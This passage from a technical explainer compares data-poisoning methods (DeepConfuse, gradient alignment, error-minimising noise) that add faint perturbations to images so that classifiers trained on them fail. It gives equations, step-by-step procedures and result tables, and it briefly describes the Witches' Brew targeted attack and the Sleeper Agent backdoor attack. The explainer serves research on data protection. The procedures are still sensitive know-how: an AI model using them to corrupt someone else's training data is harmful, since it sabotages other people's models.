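The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no pixel value can change by more than ε. With a bound of 8/255, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a change of 3.7/255, and a raw output of 3 becomes almost the full 8/255. The protector therefore doesn't need the projection step of projected gradient descent.

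The generator receives only the image, not its label, so any difference between its patterns for cats and ships must come from the images.

### Recording a training run and replaying it

The surrogate model is a small classifier, which the paper calls the "imaginary victim classifier". Training runs for 500 trials, and each trial has these steps:

1. Give the classifier new random weights.
2. Train it on perturbed images while keeping the generator fixed, and record its weights and the batch of images at every step.
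3. Go back to the first recorded step. From the recorded weights, compute where one update on perturbed images would take the classifier, using the generator as it is now.
4. Compute the loss of this updated classifier on clean images, and change the generator's weights slightly in the direction that raises it.
5. Discard the updated classifier, move to the next recorded step, and repeat until the record ends.

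In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

$$\theta'=\theta_i-\alpha_f\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(F(x+g_\xi(x);\theta_i),y)$$

$$\xi\leftarrow\xi+\alpha_g\nabla_\xi\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta'),y)$$

where $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_g$ are the step sizes for the classifier and the generator. Feng and colleagues call the first line a pseudo-update, because the classifier never actually moves to $\theta'$. As in the two-level problem, the generator can influence the clean loss only through the weights, here $\theta'$.

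For a small step size, an approximation shows what the generator learns to do:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta')\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta_i)-\alpha_f\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{perturbed}}(\theta_i)$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, which means that a step of training on perturbed images also helps on clean ones. The generator can change only the gradient on perturbed images. It raises the clean loss by turning that gradient away from the clean one, and ideally against it. (Gradient alignment also compares gradients, but at the weights of one network that has finished training.)

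This takes much less computation than backpropagating through a whole training run, but it counts only the harm a pattern does at the next update, not harm that appears 1,000 updates later. The replay partly makes up for this by covering every stage of training, from random weights to a classifier that already fits the perturbed images.

### Why the two networks cannot simply take turns

A more obvious procedure would alternate between one update to the classifier on perturbed images and one to the generator. Feng and colleagues report that neither network converges this way. They don't analyse the reason, but the two-level problem suggests one. Its objective depends on how a classifier performs after training from start to finish on the patterns of a single generator. When the updates alternate, the patterns change at every step, so the classifier's weights come from a long series of slightly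 different generators. The generator then adapts to a classifier that no trainer would end up with. Once the classifier has learned one pattern, the generator can gain by switching to another, and this can go on indefinitely.

Keeping the generator fixed for a whole trial avoids much of this. The idea comes from Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method in which researchers keep a copy of the network fixed for a while so that the training target doesn't shift with every update.

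Restarting the classifier in each trial probably helps too. TensorClog depends on the trainer's starting weights, but DeepConfuse's generator trains against 500 random sets of weights, so its patterns can't depend on any one set. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, still class DeepConfuse as a white-box method, because nothing in its design explicitly deals with unknown weights. That label seems too strict about the weights, though it is fairer about the architecture, which stays the same in every trial.

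The procedure is more stable than plain alternation, but Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) point out in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* that it is not guaranteed to converge. They also note that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a generator that maximises it can always gain by making the classifier more confidently wrong. When they used cross-entropy in their own generator method, the gradients grew about 100 times larger than with a bounded loss, and training did not converge even when they capped the gradients. Their bounded loss is highest when the classifier gives the correct class no probability and spreads its confidence evenly over the wrong ones. They did not run this comparison in DeepConfuse, but DeepConfuse also maximises cross-entropy.

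### Saving memory

Recording every step takes a lot of storage. The CIFAR-10 classifier has about 390,000 weights, which take up 1.6 megabytes, and one pass over the data in batches of 64 takes 782 steps. Recording that pass would take about 1.2 gigabytes.

Feng and colleagues avoid storing a record of the classifier's weights by keeping two copies of the generator. One copy stays fixed for the trial and perturbs the images the classifier trains on. At each step, before updating the classifier, they compute the pseudo-update from its current weights and use it to change the other copy. When the trial ends, the changed copy replaces the fixed one. The classifier goes through the same sequence of weights as before, because the copy that perturbs its images is still fixed. The generator also gets the same updates, but each one is computed while the classifier weights it needs are already in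 memory.

### The original results

Feng and colleagues tested DeepConfuse on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, jellyfish and bulbuls (a family of songbirds). They repeated each experiment ten times, and the ± figures are standard deviations.

| Dataset | Bound ε | Random guessing | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10% | 99.32 ± 0.05% | 0.25 ± 0.04% |
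| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 10% | 77.28 ± 0.17% | 28.77 ± 2.80% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 | 50% | 88.5 ± 2.32% | 54.2 ± 11.19% |

The MNIST result is the most dramatic, but its bound of ε = 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255. It lets a black pixel turn 30% grey, which is easy to see. MNIST is also unusual in that most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a trainer could remove most of such a pattern by rounding every pixel to black or white. When Feng and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05, accuracy fell suddenly once ε passed 0.15, which is still almost five times the usual bound. They suspect a connection with earlier work on adversarial examples, which could guarantee a network's robustness on MNIST at an ε of 0.1.

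Only the CIFAR-10 experiment uses roughly the standard bound. Accuracy drops sharply there, but it is still almost three times that of random guessing. The classifier, which has five convolutional layers, is also weak even on clean data, reaching 77% compared with 93% to 95% for ResNet-18.

The ImageNet experiment is too small to show much. It has 2,600 training images and 100 test images, so each test image counts for one percentage point. The standard error of the ten-run average is about 3.5 points, which makes 54.2% indistinguishable from the 50% expected from random guessing. But individual runs vary widely, and a network one standard deviation above the average would score 65%. Feng, Cai and Zhou warn about this variance in the instructions for their released code, *DeepConfuse*, and recommend several runs. The bound in this experiment is also more than three times 8/255.

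### What 0.25% accuracy implies

Any rule whose answers are unrelated to the true digit, such as guessing at random or always answering "7", would be right about 10% of the time. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, that is about 1,000 correct answers, give or take 30. The network trained on DeepConfuse's images got about 25 right. To get so few right, it must be responding to the true digit but consistently giving a different one as its answer.

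A simpler model shows how this can happen. Feng and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on clean and on perturbed digits. The weights for a digit looked like a template of it after clean training, but after perturbed training they pointed in the opposite direction and put much of their emphasis on the corners of the image. The corners of a clean digit are blank, so a pattern added there is a shortcut during training. Clean test digits lack that pattern, so their scores depend on the reversed template, which gives a clean "3" a low score for being a 3.

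Fowl and colleagues, who found scores below chance with adversarial poisoning, offer a related explanation. Their perturbations add features of a wrong class to a correctly labelled image, so training on such images resembles training on wrongly labelled ones. DeepConfuse's objective rewards the same outcome, since the loss on clean images is highest when the classifier is confidently wrong.

Accuracy below chance does not necessarily mean better protection than accuracy at chance. If a two-class network is always wrong, the trainer can make it always right by swapping its answers. With ten classes, how much accuracy the trainer can recover by remapping the answers depends on how consistent the mistakes are.

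Feng and colleagues also tested a variant that makes the mistakes consistent. For each digit, they chose the next one up as the wrong label, with 9 going to 0. They then lowered the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The trained network gave the chosen wrong answer for 79.7% of clean test digits and the correct answer for 1.48%. This gives an attacker a lot of control, but it is weak protection because a trainer with a few clean labelled digits could notice the shift, subtract one from every answer, and have a classifier that is right 79.7% of the time.

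### Removing the image and keeping the pattern

Feng and colleagues suspected that the classifier was learning the perturbations more than the images. To check, they took a classifier trained on perturbed images, gave it the perturbations alone, and counted how often it predicted the class of the image that the generator had made each perturbation for.

| Dataset | Perturbations for training images | Perturbations for test images |
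|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.62% | 95.15% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 88.87% | 93.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.57% | 72.98% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier identifies the label from a faint pattern 73% of the time, but from a clean photograph only 29%. This shows that the pattern is enough for the classifier to find the label, but not that the classifier doesn't use the picture. On MNIST it must use the picture, because otherwise its accuracy on clean digits would be near 10%.

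The generator had never processed the test images and does not receive labels, so it could add the right pattern only by recognising what was in the picture. In effect, it classifies images about as well as an ordinary classifier and outputs the class as a faint pattern. The class could be recovered from 72.98% of its CIFAR-10 test patterns, compared with 77.28% accuracy for the small classifier trained on clean photographs.

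The patterns are also simple. Yu and colleagues found that a linear model could sort the training perturbations by label without error. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) tested the perturbed images, which are all a trainer would have, and found that a linear classifier fitted 98.99% of them, compared with 48.04% of the clean images. DeepConfuse makes a separate perturbation for each image, but those within a class evidently have a lot in common, as with class-wise random noise.

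Feng and colleagues attribute this to the partly linear behaviour of deep networks, which lets small pixel changes add up as they do in the matched filter. In their explanation, the perturbation accounts for most of the drop in training loss.

### Other classifiers and partly protected data

A protector rarely knows which classifier the trainer will use. On MNIST, Feng and colleagues tried networks with half and double the number of channels, a random forest of 300 decision trees that vote on the answer, and a support vector machine. On CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet pair, they tried several versions of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. The perturbations transferred well in all these tests. The random forest is the most surprising case, because it has no gradients and learns differently from the surrogate. This result fits the idea that the patterns are simple enough for almost any learner to pick up.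 But the forest and the support vector machine were tested only on MNIST, where the bound on the perturbations was large.

Mixing in clean data weakens the protection. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, observed that MNIST classifiers stayed accurate as long as fewer than 60% of the training images were perturbed, even at an ε of 0.3. The researchers replied that perturbing most of the data is realistic because the owner in their scenario controls the whole release. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and Wu likewise found no large drop in accuracy when part of the data stayed clean. They add that a trainer might respond by discarding the perturbed images, which may be all the owner wants.

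### Later re-runs

The original paper does not compare DeepConfuse with any competing method. The same reviewer asked for a baseline, and the researchers replied that earlier poisoning methods had different aims and had been tested only on small datasets, in one case with 1,000 samples. Independent figures come from other researchers who used DeepConfuse as a baseline for their own methods.

Yuan and Wu tested it on the same three datasets with the same bounds, and the protection was much weaker. With the trainer using the surrogate's architecture, accuracy fell from 99.49% to 46.21% on MNIST and from 78.12% to 44.84% on CIFAR-10. On the two ImageNet classes it fell only from 96.0% to 93.0%, so there was hardly any protection at all. Liu, Wang and Gao got much better results on CIFAR-10:

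| Re-run | Trainer's network | Clean training | DeepConfuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Wu | ResNet-18 | 91.92% | 41.10% |
| Yuan and Wu | DenseNet-121 | 92.71% | 54.99% |
| Liu, Wang and Gao | ResNet-18 | 92.36% | 22.74% |
| Liu, Wang and Gao | VGG-16 | 91.18% | 25.35% |
| Liu, Wang and Gao | ResNet-50 | 92.14% | 20.56% |
| Liu, Wang and Gao | DenseNet-121 | 92.10% | 21.44% |
| Liu, Wang and Gao | WRN-28-10, a wider ResNet | 92.86% | 29.02% |

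For DenseNet-121, the two re-runs differ by more than 33 points at the same bound. Fowl and colleagues list 31.10% for ResNet-18, which lies between the two figures for that network.

Some of the gap probably comes from the surrogate, because Yuan and Wu replaced the original five-layer classifier with one that has two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They also used early stopping, and the learning curves of Liu, Wang and Gao show that accuracy on DeepConfuse's images peaks early in training and then declines. Yuan and Wu's trouble getting DeepConfuse to converge may also have contributed, since two generators from an unstable procedure can easily differ in quality.

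DeepConfuse can still be effective despite the higher accuracies. In 2026, Hapuarachchi and Xiong fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on protected CIFAR-10 images, and DeepConfuse limited its accuracy to 40.21%, the third-lowest among eight methods. In a separate test, however, adversarial training undid the protection.

DeepConfuse seems to work less well when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, Liu, Wang and Gao measured 25.73% accuracy with DeepConfuse, compared with 70.59% after training on clean images and 8.35% with their own generator method. On larger photographs, Yuan and Wu found visible artefacts in DeepConfuse's images.

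### A slow start, then one pass per image

According to the released code, training the CIFAR-10 generator takes about five to seven days on a single GPU, or roughly 14 to 20 minutes for each of the 500 trials. Later papers repeat the total, and Fowl and colleagues add that it applies to simple datasets. Yuan and Wu's method, which replaces the surrogate with a formula for how very wide networks train, took five hours to perturb CIFAR-10.

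The protector also needs labelled clean images to train the classifier and to measure the clean loss. A social media company has plenty of these, but a person with a few hundred selfies would have to use other people's pictures or a generator that someone else had trained.

Once trained, the generator can perturb a new image in a single forward pass, without optimisation or a label. Methods that optimise each perturbation separately need many steps of gradient descent for every new image. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers describe a company that sells surveillance cameras, usually to the police, and doesn't want outsiders to train a classifier on the footage. The company can't use synthetic data because the pictures have to be real, but its cameras could send perturbed versions in real time.

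This use depends on the generator working for images outside its training set. Liu, Wang and Gao object that the original paper never discusses this. They are right that it doesn't discuss whether the protection carries over to new images, but the patterns for test images in the noise-only experiment are indirect evidence that it does. A classifier recovers the correct class from the pattern for 73% of new CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79% of training images.

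Liu, Wang and Gao trained generators on part of CIFAR-10 and used them to perturb all of it. DeepConfuse did considerably worse than their own method, which still held accuracy to about 20% when its generator was trained on 60% of the images. Their method keeps the encoder-decoder design but changes the optimisation and the loss, so DeepConfuse's weakness probably doesn't come from using a generator. *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (2025) builds on the idea by training a generator in alternation with several surrogate models, each for a different computer vision task, to make the same protected image unusable for all of those tasks.

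None of these tests covers a class that was missing from the generator's training data. A generator trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes has no pattern specific to an eleventh class, and in face recognition every new user is a new class.

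## Gradient alignment: steering training towards wrong answers

Fowl and colleagues presented gradient alignment in 2021 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The method optimises the pixels directly and needs only one classifier, trained once on clean images, whereas DeepConfuse trains 500 classifiers to produce one generator. The protector works out which change of weights would make this one classifier get clean images wrong, then perturbs the images so that training on them changes the weights in that way.

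### From one target image to a whole dataset

The technique comes from *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), an attack with a much narrower aim. It makes a network misclassify one particular image, for example by taking one photograph of an otter for a dog. An attacker with full control of the training set could add the otter picture with the label "dog", and every training step on it would teach the network the mistake. Geiping and colleagues assume that a person checks the data, which rules this out. Their attacker instead makes faint changes to a small share of the training images, usually less than 1%. The altered images show real dogs and have correct labels, but the changes make their gradient resemble that of the mislabelled otter, so the network learns the mistake without training on the otter itself.

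They match only the direction of the two gradients. Gradient lengths vary so much over the course of training that no fixed set of images could match them throughout. (For small, thin networks, they found that matching the length as well could work better.)

Repeating this attack for every image would not protect a dataset. Fowl and colleagues point out that getting a single image misclassified can require changing 10% of the training data, and that such attacks often fail with more than a handful of targets. They therefore perturb every training image, and replace the gradient of one mislabelled picture with one for misclassifying all the clean images at once.

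### The alignment objective

The protector compares two gradients, both taken at the weights $\theta$ of the trained surrogate:

$$T=\nabla_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}'(F(x_i;\theta),y_i),\qquad G=\nabla_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

$T$ is the target gradient. It comes from the clean images and a loss $\mathcal{L}'$ that is low when the network gets them wrong, so a descent step along $T$ makes the network worse. $G$ is the gradient that ordinary training on the perturbed images would produce. The protector adjusts the perturbations to minimise

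$$\mathcal{A}=1-\frac{T\cdot G}{\|T\|\,\|G\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

For CIFAR-10, the procedure has these steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the clean images for 40 epochs, then fix its weights.
2. Compute the target gradient.
3. Start from random perturbations within the bound.
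4. Apply random augmentation, such as shifts and mirroring, to the perturbed images and compute the alignment loss $\mathcal{A}$. Backpropagate to find how each pixel value affects it.
5. Change the pixel values with one step of signed Adam, and project them back within the bound.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been 240 updates.
7. Start again from new random perturbations, for eight attempts in all, and keep the set with the lowest alignment loss.

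Adam bases each step on running averages of recent gradients. The signed version keeps only the sign of that step, so every pixel value moves by the same amount.

The augmentation in step 4 matters because most trainers also shift and mirror their images, and a pattern optimised for one exact position may fail once the image is shifted or mirrored. In Geiping and colleagues' tests with single target images, the attack always succeeded when the trainer did not augment the images, but only 32.5% of the time when the trainer did. Augmenting during the optimisation as well raised the rate to 91.25%.

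On four GPUs, the surrogate takes 12.5 minutes to train and each attempt takes 140 minutes. The full procedure takes almost 19 hours, or about 75 GPU-hours, compared with 120 to 170 for DeepConfuse's generator. Gradient alignment trains one classifier rather than 500 like DeepConfuse, but it saves much less GPU time than that difference suggests because most of the time goes into optimising pixels.

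### Reverse cross-entropy

The loss $\mathcal{L}'$ is the reverse cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class, then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p,\qquad \mathcal{L}'=-\log(1-p)$$

The original formula for gradient alignment contains only the probability of the correct class, and its value falls as that probability falls. It includes no wrong class, although *Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as alignment to "target-class gradients", which sounds as if the protector chooses a wrong class for each image.

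The loss comes from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019), which trained networks with the ordinary loss on one set of images and the reverse loss on another, to find weights that fit the training data but fail on new data. A ResNet-18 trained this way on photographs of house numbers classified every training image correctly but only 28.2% of the test images, compared with 97.1% after ordinary training. So the weights a protector wants exist, but ordinary training on clean images doesn't normally reach them. Gradient alignment tries to make training reach them by changing the images.

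For a single image, the two gradients always lie along the same line. Differentiating both losses gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{p}\nabla_\theta p,\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}'=\frac{1}{1-p}\nabla_\theta p$$

and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}'=-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$$

At $p=0.5$ the reverse gradient is exactly the negative of the ordinary one. At $p=0.99$ it is −99 times the ordinary one.

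This large factor makes up for the small ordinary gradient on a trained network. The derivative of the ordinary loss with respect to the correct class's score is $-(1-p)$, which is only −0.01 at $p=0.99$. For the reverse loss it is $p$, or 0.99. On a trained surrogate, the ordinary gradient is already close to zero, so TensorClog's objective can reduce it little further, but the reverse gradient is near full strength.

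The factor also changes the direction of the total gradient when the protector adds up the gradients of many images. If the protector used the negative of the ordinary gradient, the few images that the surrogate still found difficult would dominate the sum. With the reverse loss, the images that the surrogate classifies confidently count fully, and these are nearly all the images once the surrogate is trained.

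The protector doesn't choose a wrong class, but the surrogate's predictions in effect determine one. A descent step on the reverse loss raises the scores of the other classes in proportion to the probabilities they already have. If the surrogate gives a cat picture a probability of 0.99 for "cat", 0.008 for "dog" and 0.002 for everything else, most of the increase goes to "dog".

### The connection with DeepConfuse

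DeepConfuse looks quite different, but for small steps the pseudo-update that Feng and colleagues use also pushes the gradient on perturbed images against the gradient on clean ones. Write $\nabla\mathcal{L}_j$ for the ordinary gradient of clean image $j$, and $p_j$ for the probability of its correct class. Leaving out the constant step size, the two methods then try to increase

$$-\sum_j\nabla\mathcal{L}_j\cdot G\quad\text{(DeepConfuse)}$$

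$$-\frac{1}{\|T\|\,\|G\|}\sum_j\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_j\cdot G\quad\text{(gradient alignment)}$$

Gradient alignment gives more weight to images the network classifies with high confidence. It ignores gradient length, whereas DeepConfuse can also improve its objective by making $G$ longer.

The larger difference is where each method takes the gradients. DeepConfuse takes them throughout 500 training runs that start from random weights, with classifiers learning from perturbed images. Gradient alignment takes them only at the end of one run on clean images. This is a poor imitation of what the trainer will do, but it avoids retraining a classifier every time the perturbations change.

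DeepConfuse optimises the weights of a generator, so it can only use patterns that the generator can produce from the image. Gradient alignment optimises some 150 million pixel values directly, which gives it more freedom. It also uses each image's label, which DeepConfuse's generator never receives. However, gradient alignment needs a separate optimisation for each new image.

### ImageNet and other networks

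Fowl and colleagues tested gradient alignment on the full ImageNet collection, whereas DeepConfuse's original experiment used only two classes. They used a publicly available ResNet-18 as the surrogate and perturbed the images in batches of 25,000 to save memory, with a new target gradient for each batch. They then trained a fresh ResNet-18 for 40 epochs. Accuracy fell from 65.70% with clean images to 37.58% with perturbations at the usual bound of 8/255, and to 27.49% at 16/255.

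These are large drops on a realistic dataset, and they might satisfy a company that wants to stay ahead of a competitor. But random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy, so the network still learned a lot about real photographs. Perturbing the images is also slow. Each batch took just under 17 hours, and more than a million images fill at least 40 batches, so one set of GPUs would need at least four weeks to process them all.

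For CIFAR-10, the researchers computed perturbations on ResNet-18, then trained five architectures on the perturbed images with a popular public training recipe that they had not used to optimise the perturbations. The figures are accuracies on clean test images.

| Trainer's network | Clean training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 90.76% | 66.58% | 48.27% | 31.86% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.16% | 68.15% | 55.34% | 43.14% |
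| GoogLeNet | 93.87% | 71.02% | 55.49% | 45.37% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.80% | 70.12% | 49.23% | 38.51% |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.10% | 66.71% | 51.03% | 39.19% |

The protection transfers well between architectures. At 8/255, three of the four other networks did worse than ResNet-18, the protector's surrogate. The training recipe seems to matter more, since ResNet-18 reached only 36.83% accuracy when the trainer used the protector's own recipe.

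In every row, the protection is also far from complete. Even at 16/255, twice the usual bound, the networks classify between a third and almost half of the clean photographs correctly. Within three months, Fowl and colleagues had surpassed their own method with adversarial poisoning.

### Faces

Face recognition is a harder test because the people to be recognised usually aren't in the training set. The trainer teaches a network to tell one group of people apart, then discards its final layer and uses the rest to turn any face into a list of numbers. To identify someone in a new photograph, the system compares that face's list with those from reference photographs of known people and picks the closest. The protector can make the lists less useful by perturbing the training images, but has no control over the reference photographs.

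Fowl and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 8,806 people for training and 1,000 others for testing. They also tested verification (deciding whether two photographs show the same person) on separate collections, including Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and AgeDB.

| Bound | Identification, CelebA | Verification, LFW | Verification, AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 91.02% | 97.93% | 85.40% |
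| 8/255 | 85.54% | 95.20% | 76.88% |
| 16/255 | 61.53% | 76.03% | 59.45% |
| 32/255 | 39.77% | 70.55% | 59.87% |

At the usual bound, the system still identifies more than five in six photographs correctly. The researchers argue that a few percentage points of accuracy can be enough for a company to keep its commercial advantage. That may be true, but it does little for someone who doesn't want a stranger's software to recognise them. Bounds two to four times as large do more damage, but they also make the changes easier to see, and people look at faces closely.

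The optimisation was shorter than for CIFAR-10, with 50 steps and a single attempt, so these results may understate what the method can do. A larger surrogate made the protection stronger. When the protector used ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18, identification at 8/255 fell to 79.53% and verification on AgeDB to 63.78%, although the trainer still used ResNet-18.

### Crafting one image at a time

The alignment objective ties all the images together, because the length of $G$ depends on every one of them. A social media company receives photographs one by one and would want to protect each as it arrives. Fowl and colleagues make this possible with a small change, which is to treat the denominator of the cosine as a constant when computing how to change the pixels. What remains is a sum,

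$$T\cdot G=\sum_j T\cdot g_j$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of perturbed image $j$ alone. Changing one image affects only its own term. The protector therefore needs just the surrogate and a stored copy of the target gradient, and could even perturb the images on users' own devices.

Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which the change makes no difference. The optimiser uses only signs, so the two versions agree on a pixel value $d$ of image $j$ whenever their derivatives have the same sign. The full derivative of the cosine is

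$$\frac{1}{\|T\|\,\|G\|}\left(\frac{\partial(T\cdot g_j)}{\partial d}-\|T\|\cos\varphi\,\frac{\partial\|G\|}{\partial d}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $T$ and $G$. The one-at-a-time version keeps only the first term. The sign is certain to stay the same if

$$\|T\|\left|\frac{\partial\|G\|}{\partial d}\right|<\left|\frac{\partial(T\cdot g_j)}{\partial d}\right|$$

The published condition omits the factor $\|T\|$, which the proof drops by mistake. Scaling the target gradient to length 1 easily fixes this, since it changes neither the cosine nor any sign. Another gap is that signed Adam averages over past steps, so two versions with matching signs at every step could still occasionally move a pixel differently.

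A large dataset isn't enough to make the condition hold, because one image hardly affects either the length of the total gradient or $T\cdot G$. With $T$ scaled to length 1, the left side measures how far $g_j$ changes along the direction of $G$, and the right side measures how far it changes along $T$. The two become similar as $G$ turns towards $T$, so the versions should mostly agree while the alignment is weak and differ more as it improves. Once the alignment is good, the one-at-a-time version can still gain by lengthening an image's gradient in the target direction, which the cosine doesn't reward.

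The experiments suggest that protectors lose nothing by working one image at a time. In the same test, Fowl and colleagues also addressed the problem that an owner may have few images. They trained the surrogate and computed the target gradient on only part of CIFAR-10, as if each part belonged to a separate owner, and trained the surrogate for more epochs to compensate for having fewer images.

| Data available to the protector | Accuracy, optimised together | Accuracy, optimised one at a time |
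|---|---|---|
| 100% (50,000 images) | 46.66% | not tested |
| 10% (5,000 images) | 44.09% | 36.42% |
| 5% (2,500 images) | 74.64% | 59.59% |

One-at-a-time crafting gave stronger protection in both comparisons. The difference of almost 8 points at 10% could be chance, because ResNet-18's accuracy with the full data is 46.66% here but 55.34% in the transfer test, even though both used the same bound and training recipe. The 15-point difference at 5% is less likely to be chance. The longer gradients may partly explain the stronger protection.

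Protection was about as strong with 5,000 images as with all 50,000, but much weaker with 2,500. This is more encouraging for a small company than for a private individual, who would still need thousands of labelled pictures covering all the classes.

A rough estimate of the target gradient can be enough if the owner has a good surrogate. When the researchers kept the full surrogate but estimated the target gradient from a random 10% of the images, four of the five networks in the transfer test became somewhat more accurate at 8/255, but all five became less accurate at 16/255.

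### The price of a less visible pattern

Left to itself, gradient alignment pushes most pixel values to the limit. For users' own photographs, Fowl and colleagues tried adding penalties that make the pattern less conspicuous, all within the 8/255 bound:

| Penalty | What it discourages | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.82% |
| SSIM | loss of structural similarity to the original | 51.09% |
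| Total variation | sharp differences between neighbouring pixels | 53.39% |
| ℓ2 | a large total size of the changes | 69.8% |

The SSIM penalty weakens the protection by about 6 points and the ℓ2 penalty by 25. The ℓ2 penalty would be expected to weaken it most, since it directly opposes moving every pixel value to the limit, whereas SSIM tolerates strong changes in busy parts of a picture. But the protector can adjust the strength of each penalty, and the results don't show how visible the patterns were to people at these settings, so it remains unclear which penalty gives the best tradeoff between protection and visibility.

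### One set of weights, many training steps

The argument for gradient alignment has an obvious gap. The protector aligns the gradients at one set of weights, those of a surrogate trained on clean images, but the trainer starts from random weights and passes through thousands of other sets, perhaps never coming near the surrogate's.

Geiping and colleagues prove that ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss until it levels off, provided the training steps are small enough and the training gradient keeps a positive cosine with the attacker's gradient at almost every step. They describe this constant alignment as their strongest assumption, and acknowledge that they enforce it at only one set of weights. As evidence that it carries over to other weights, they measured the cosine during training. With the altered images, the average cosine stayed positive in every epoch, while with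 clean images it turned negative after the early phase.

That is good evidence for a single otter. A network can misclassify one otter and still learn everything else, so the two aims hardly conflict. Misclassifying all clean images conflicts with nearly everything the network could learn from the photographs. Fowl and colleagues do not report the same measurement for their method.

The reported accuracy figures suggest that the alignment doesn't last. A network with random weights gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so its reverse cross-entropy on clean images starts at about $-\log 0.9\approx0.11$. If every small training step moved the weights in the direction the protector wants, this loss could only fall. Every image whose correct class gets a probability $p$ above one half contributes at least 0.69 to the average, so an average below 0.11 allows at most about 15%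 of images to be like that. Yet in the transfer test at 8/255, the networks classified 48% to 55% of clean test images correctly, and trained networks are usually confident. So training on the perturbed images almost certainly raised the reverse loss overall, and many of the steps must have moved the weights in the wrong direction for the protector.

The early steps are the most likely cause. In an untrained network, changing pixels by 3% probably alters the gradient only slightly, so a step on perturbed images is nearly the same as a step on clean ones. On the trained surrogate, clean photographs produce almost no ordinary gradient, so even a faint pattern can determine the direction of the total gradient. Fowl and colleagues chose a trained surrogate because earlier work had found that it gave the most stable perturbations. But alignment is also about the easiest to achieve on a trained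 network, so a low alignment loss there is weak evidence of alignment during the rest of training.

Chen and colleagues offer more direct evidence that one stage of training is a poor guide to another. They saved a ResNet-18 after 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120 epochs, and for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Gradients from consecutive saved versions were nearly at right angles, about as unrelated as those from networks with different architectures. They concluded that a protector should target the whole training process, and combined 15 saved versions from a single run. With a bound of only 2/255, their patterns cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.68%, compared with 41.35% for the best earlier method given the same amount of computation. Their method pushes an image's features towards those of a wrong class and doesn't align weight gradients, so using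 several stages may not account for all of this gain.

In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) used the same cosine objective for a backdoor attack. They suspected that perturbations optimised at fixed weights fit a cleanly trained network too closely. Retraining the surrogate on the perturbed images four times during the optimisation raised the attack's success rate from 63.49% to 85.27%. Gradient alignment keeps its surrogate fixed throughout. Retraining it four times on CIFAR-10, at 12.5 minutes each time, would add 50 minutes to each of the eight attempts and lengthen the full procedure from almost 19 hours to about 25.

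## The comparison table and where its numbers come from

In June 2021, three months after presenting gradient alignment, Fowl and colleagues compared it with five other methods in their paper on adversarial poisoning. Each score is a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after training on CIFAR-10, with perturbations bounded by 8/255.

| Protection | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
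| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 6.25% |

Two of the table's rows match an older paper that used a different training recipe, so the numbers probably don't all come from a single experiment. The three strongest methods also rank differently when other researchers run them.

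### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues lower the loss on each training image, so the protector and the trainer minimise the same quantity:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, the procedure has three steps:

1. Train a surrogate for 10 updates on the images with their current perturbations.
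2. Keep the surrogate fixed and run 20 steps of projected gradient descent on every image to lower its loss.
3. Repeat until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images.

Huang and colleagues limit how much the surrogate trains between rounds. A network fully trained on clean photographs would already have a loss near zero, leaving the protector almost nothing to lower. Early in training the loss is high, and a perturbation can reduce it before the network has learned much about the photographs. The surrogate then probably comes to rely on the perturbations, and the next round strengthens them.

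ResNet-18 reached 19.93% accuracy with sample-wise noise and 16.42% with class-wise noise. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 14.81% and 3.95%. Making the sample-wise noise took about 60% as long as training a network normally, so this method takes much less computation than DeepConfuse or gradient alignment.

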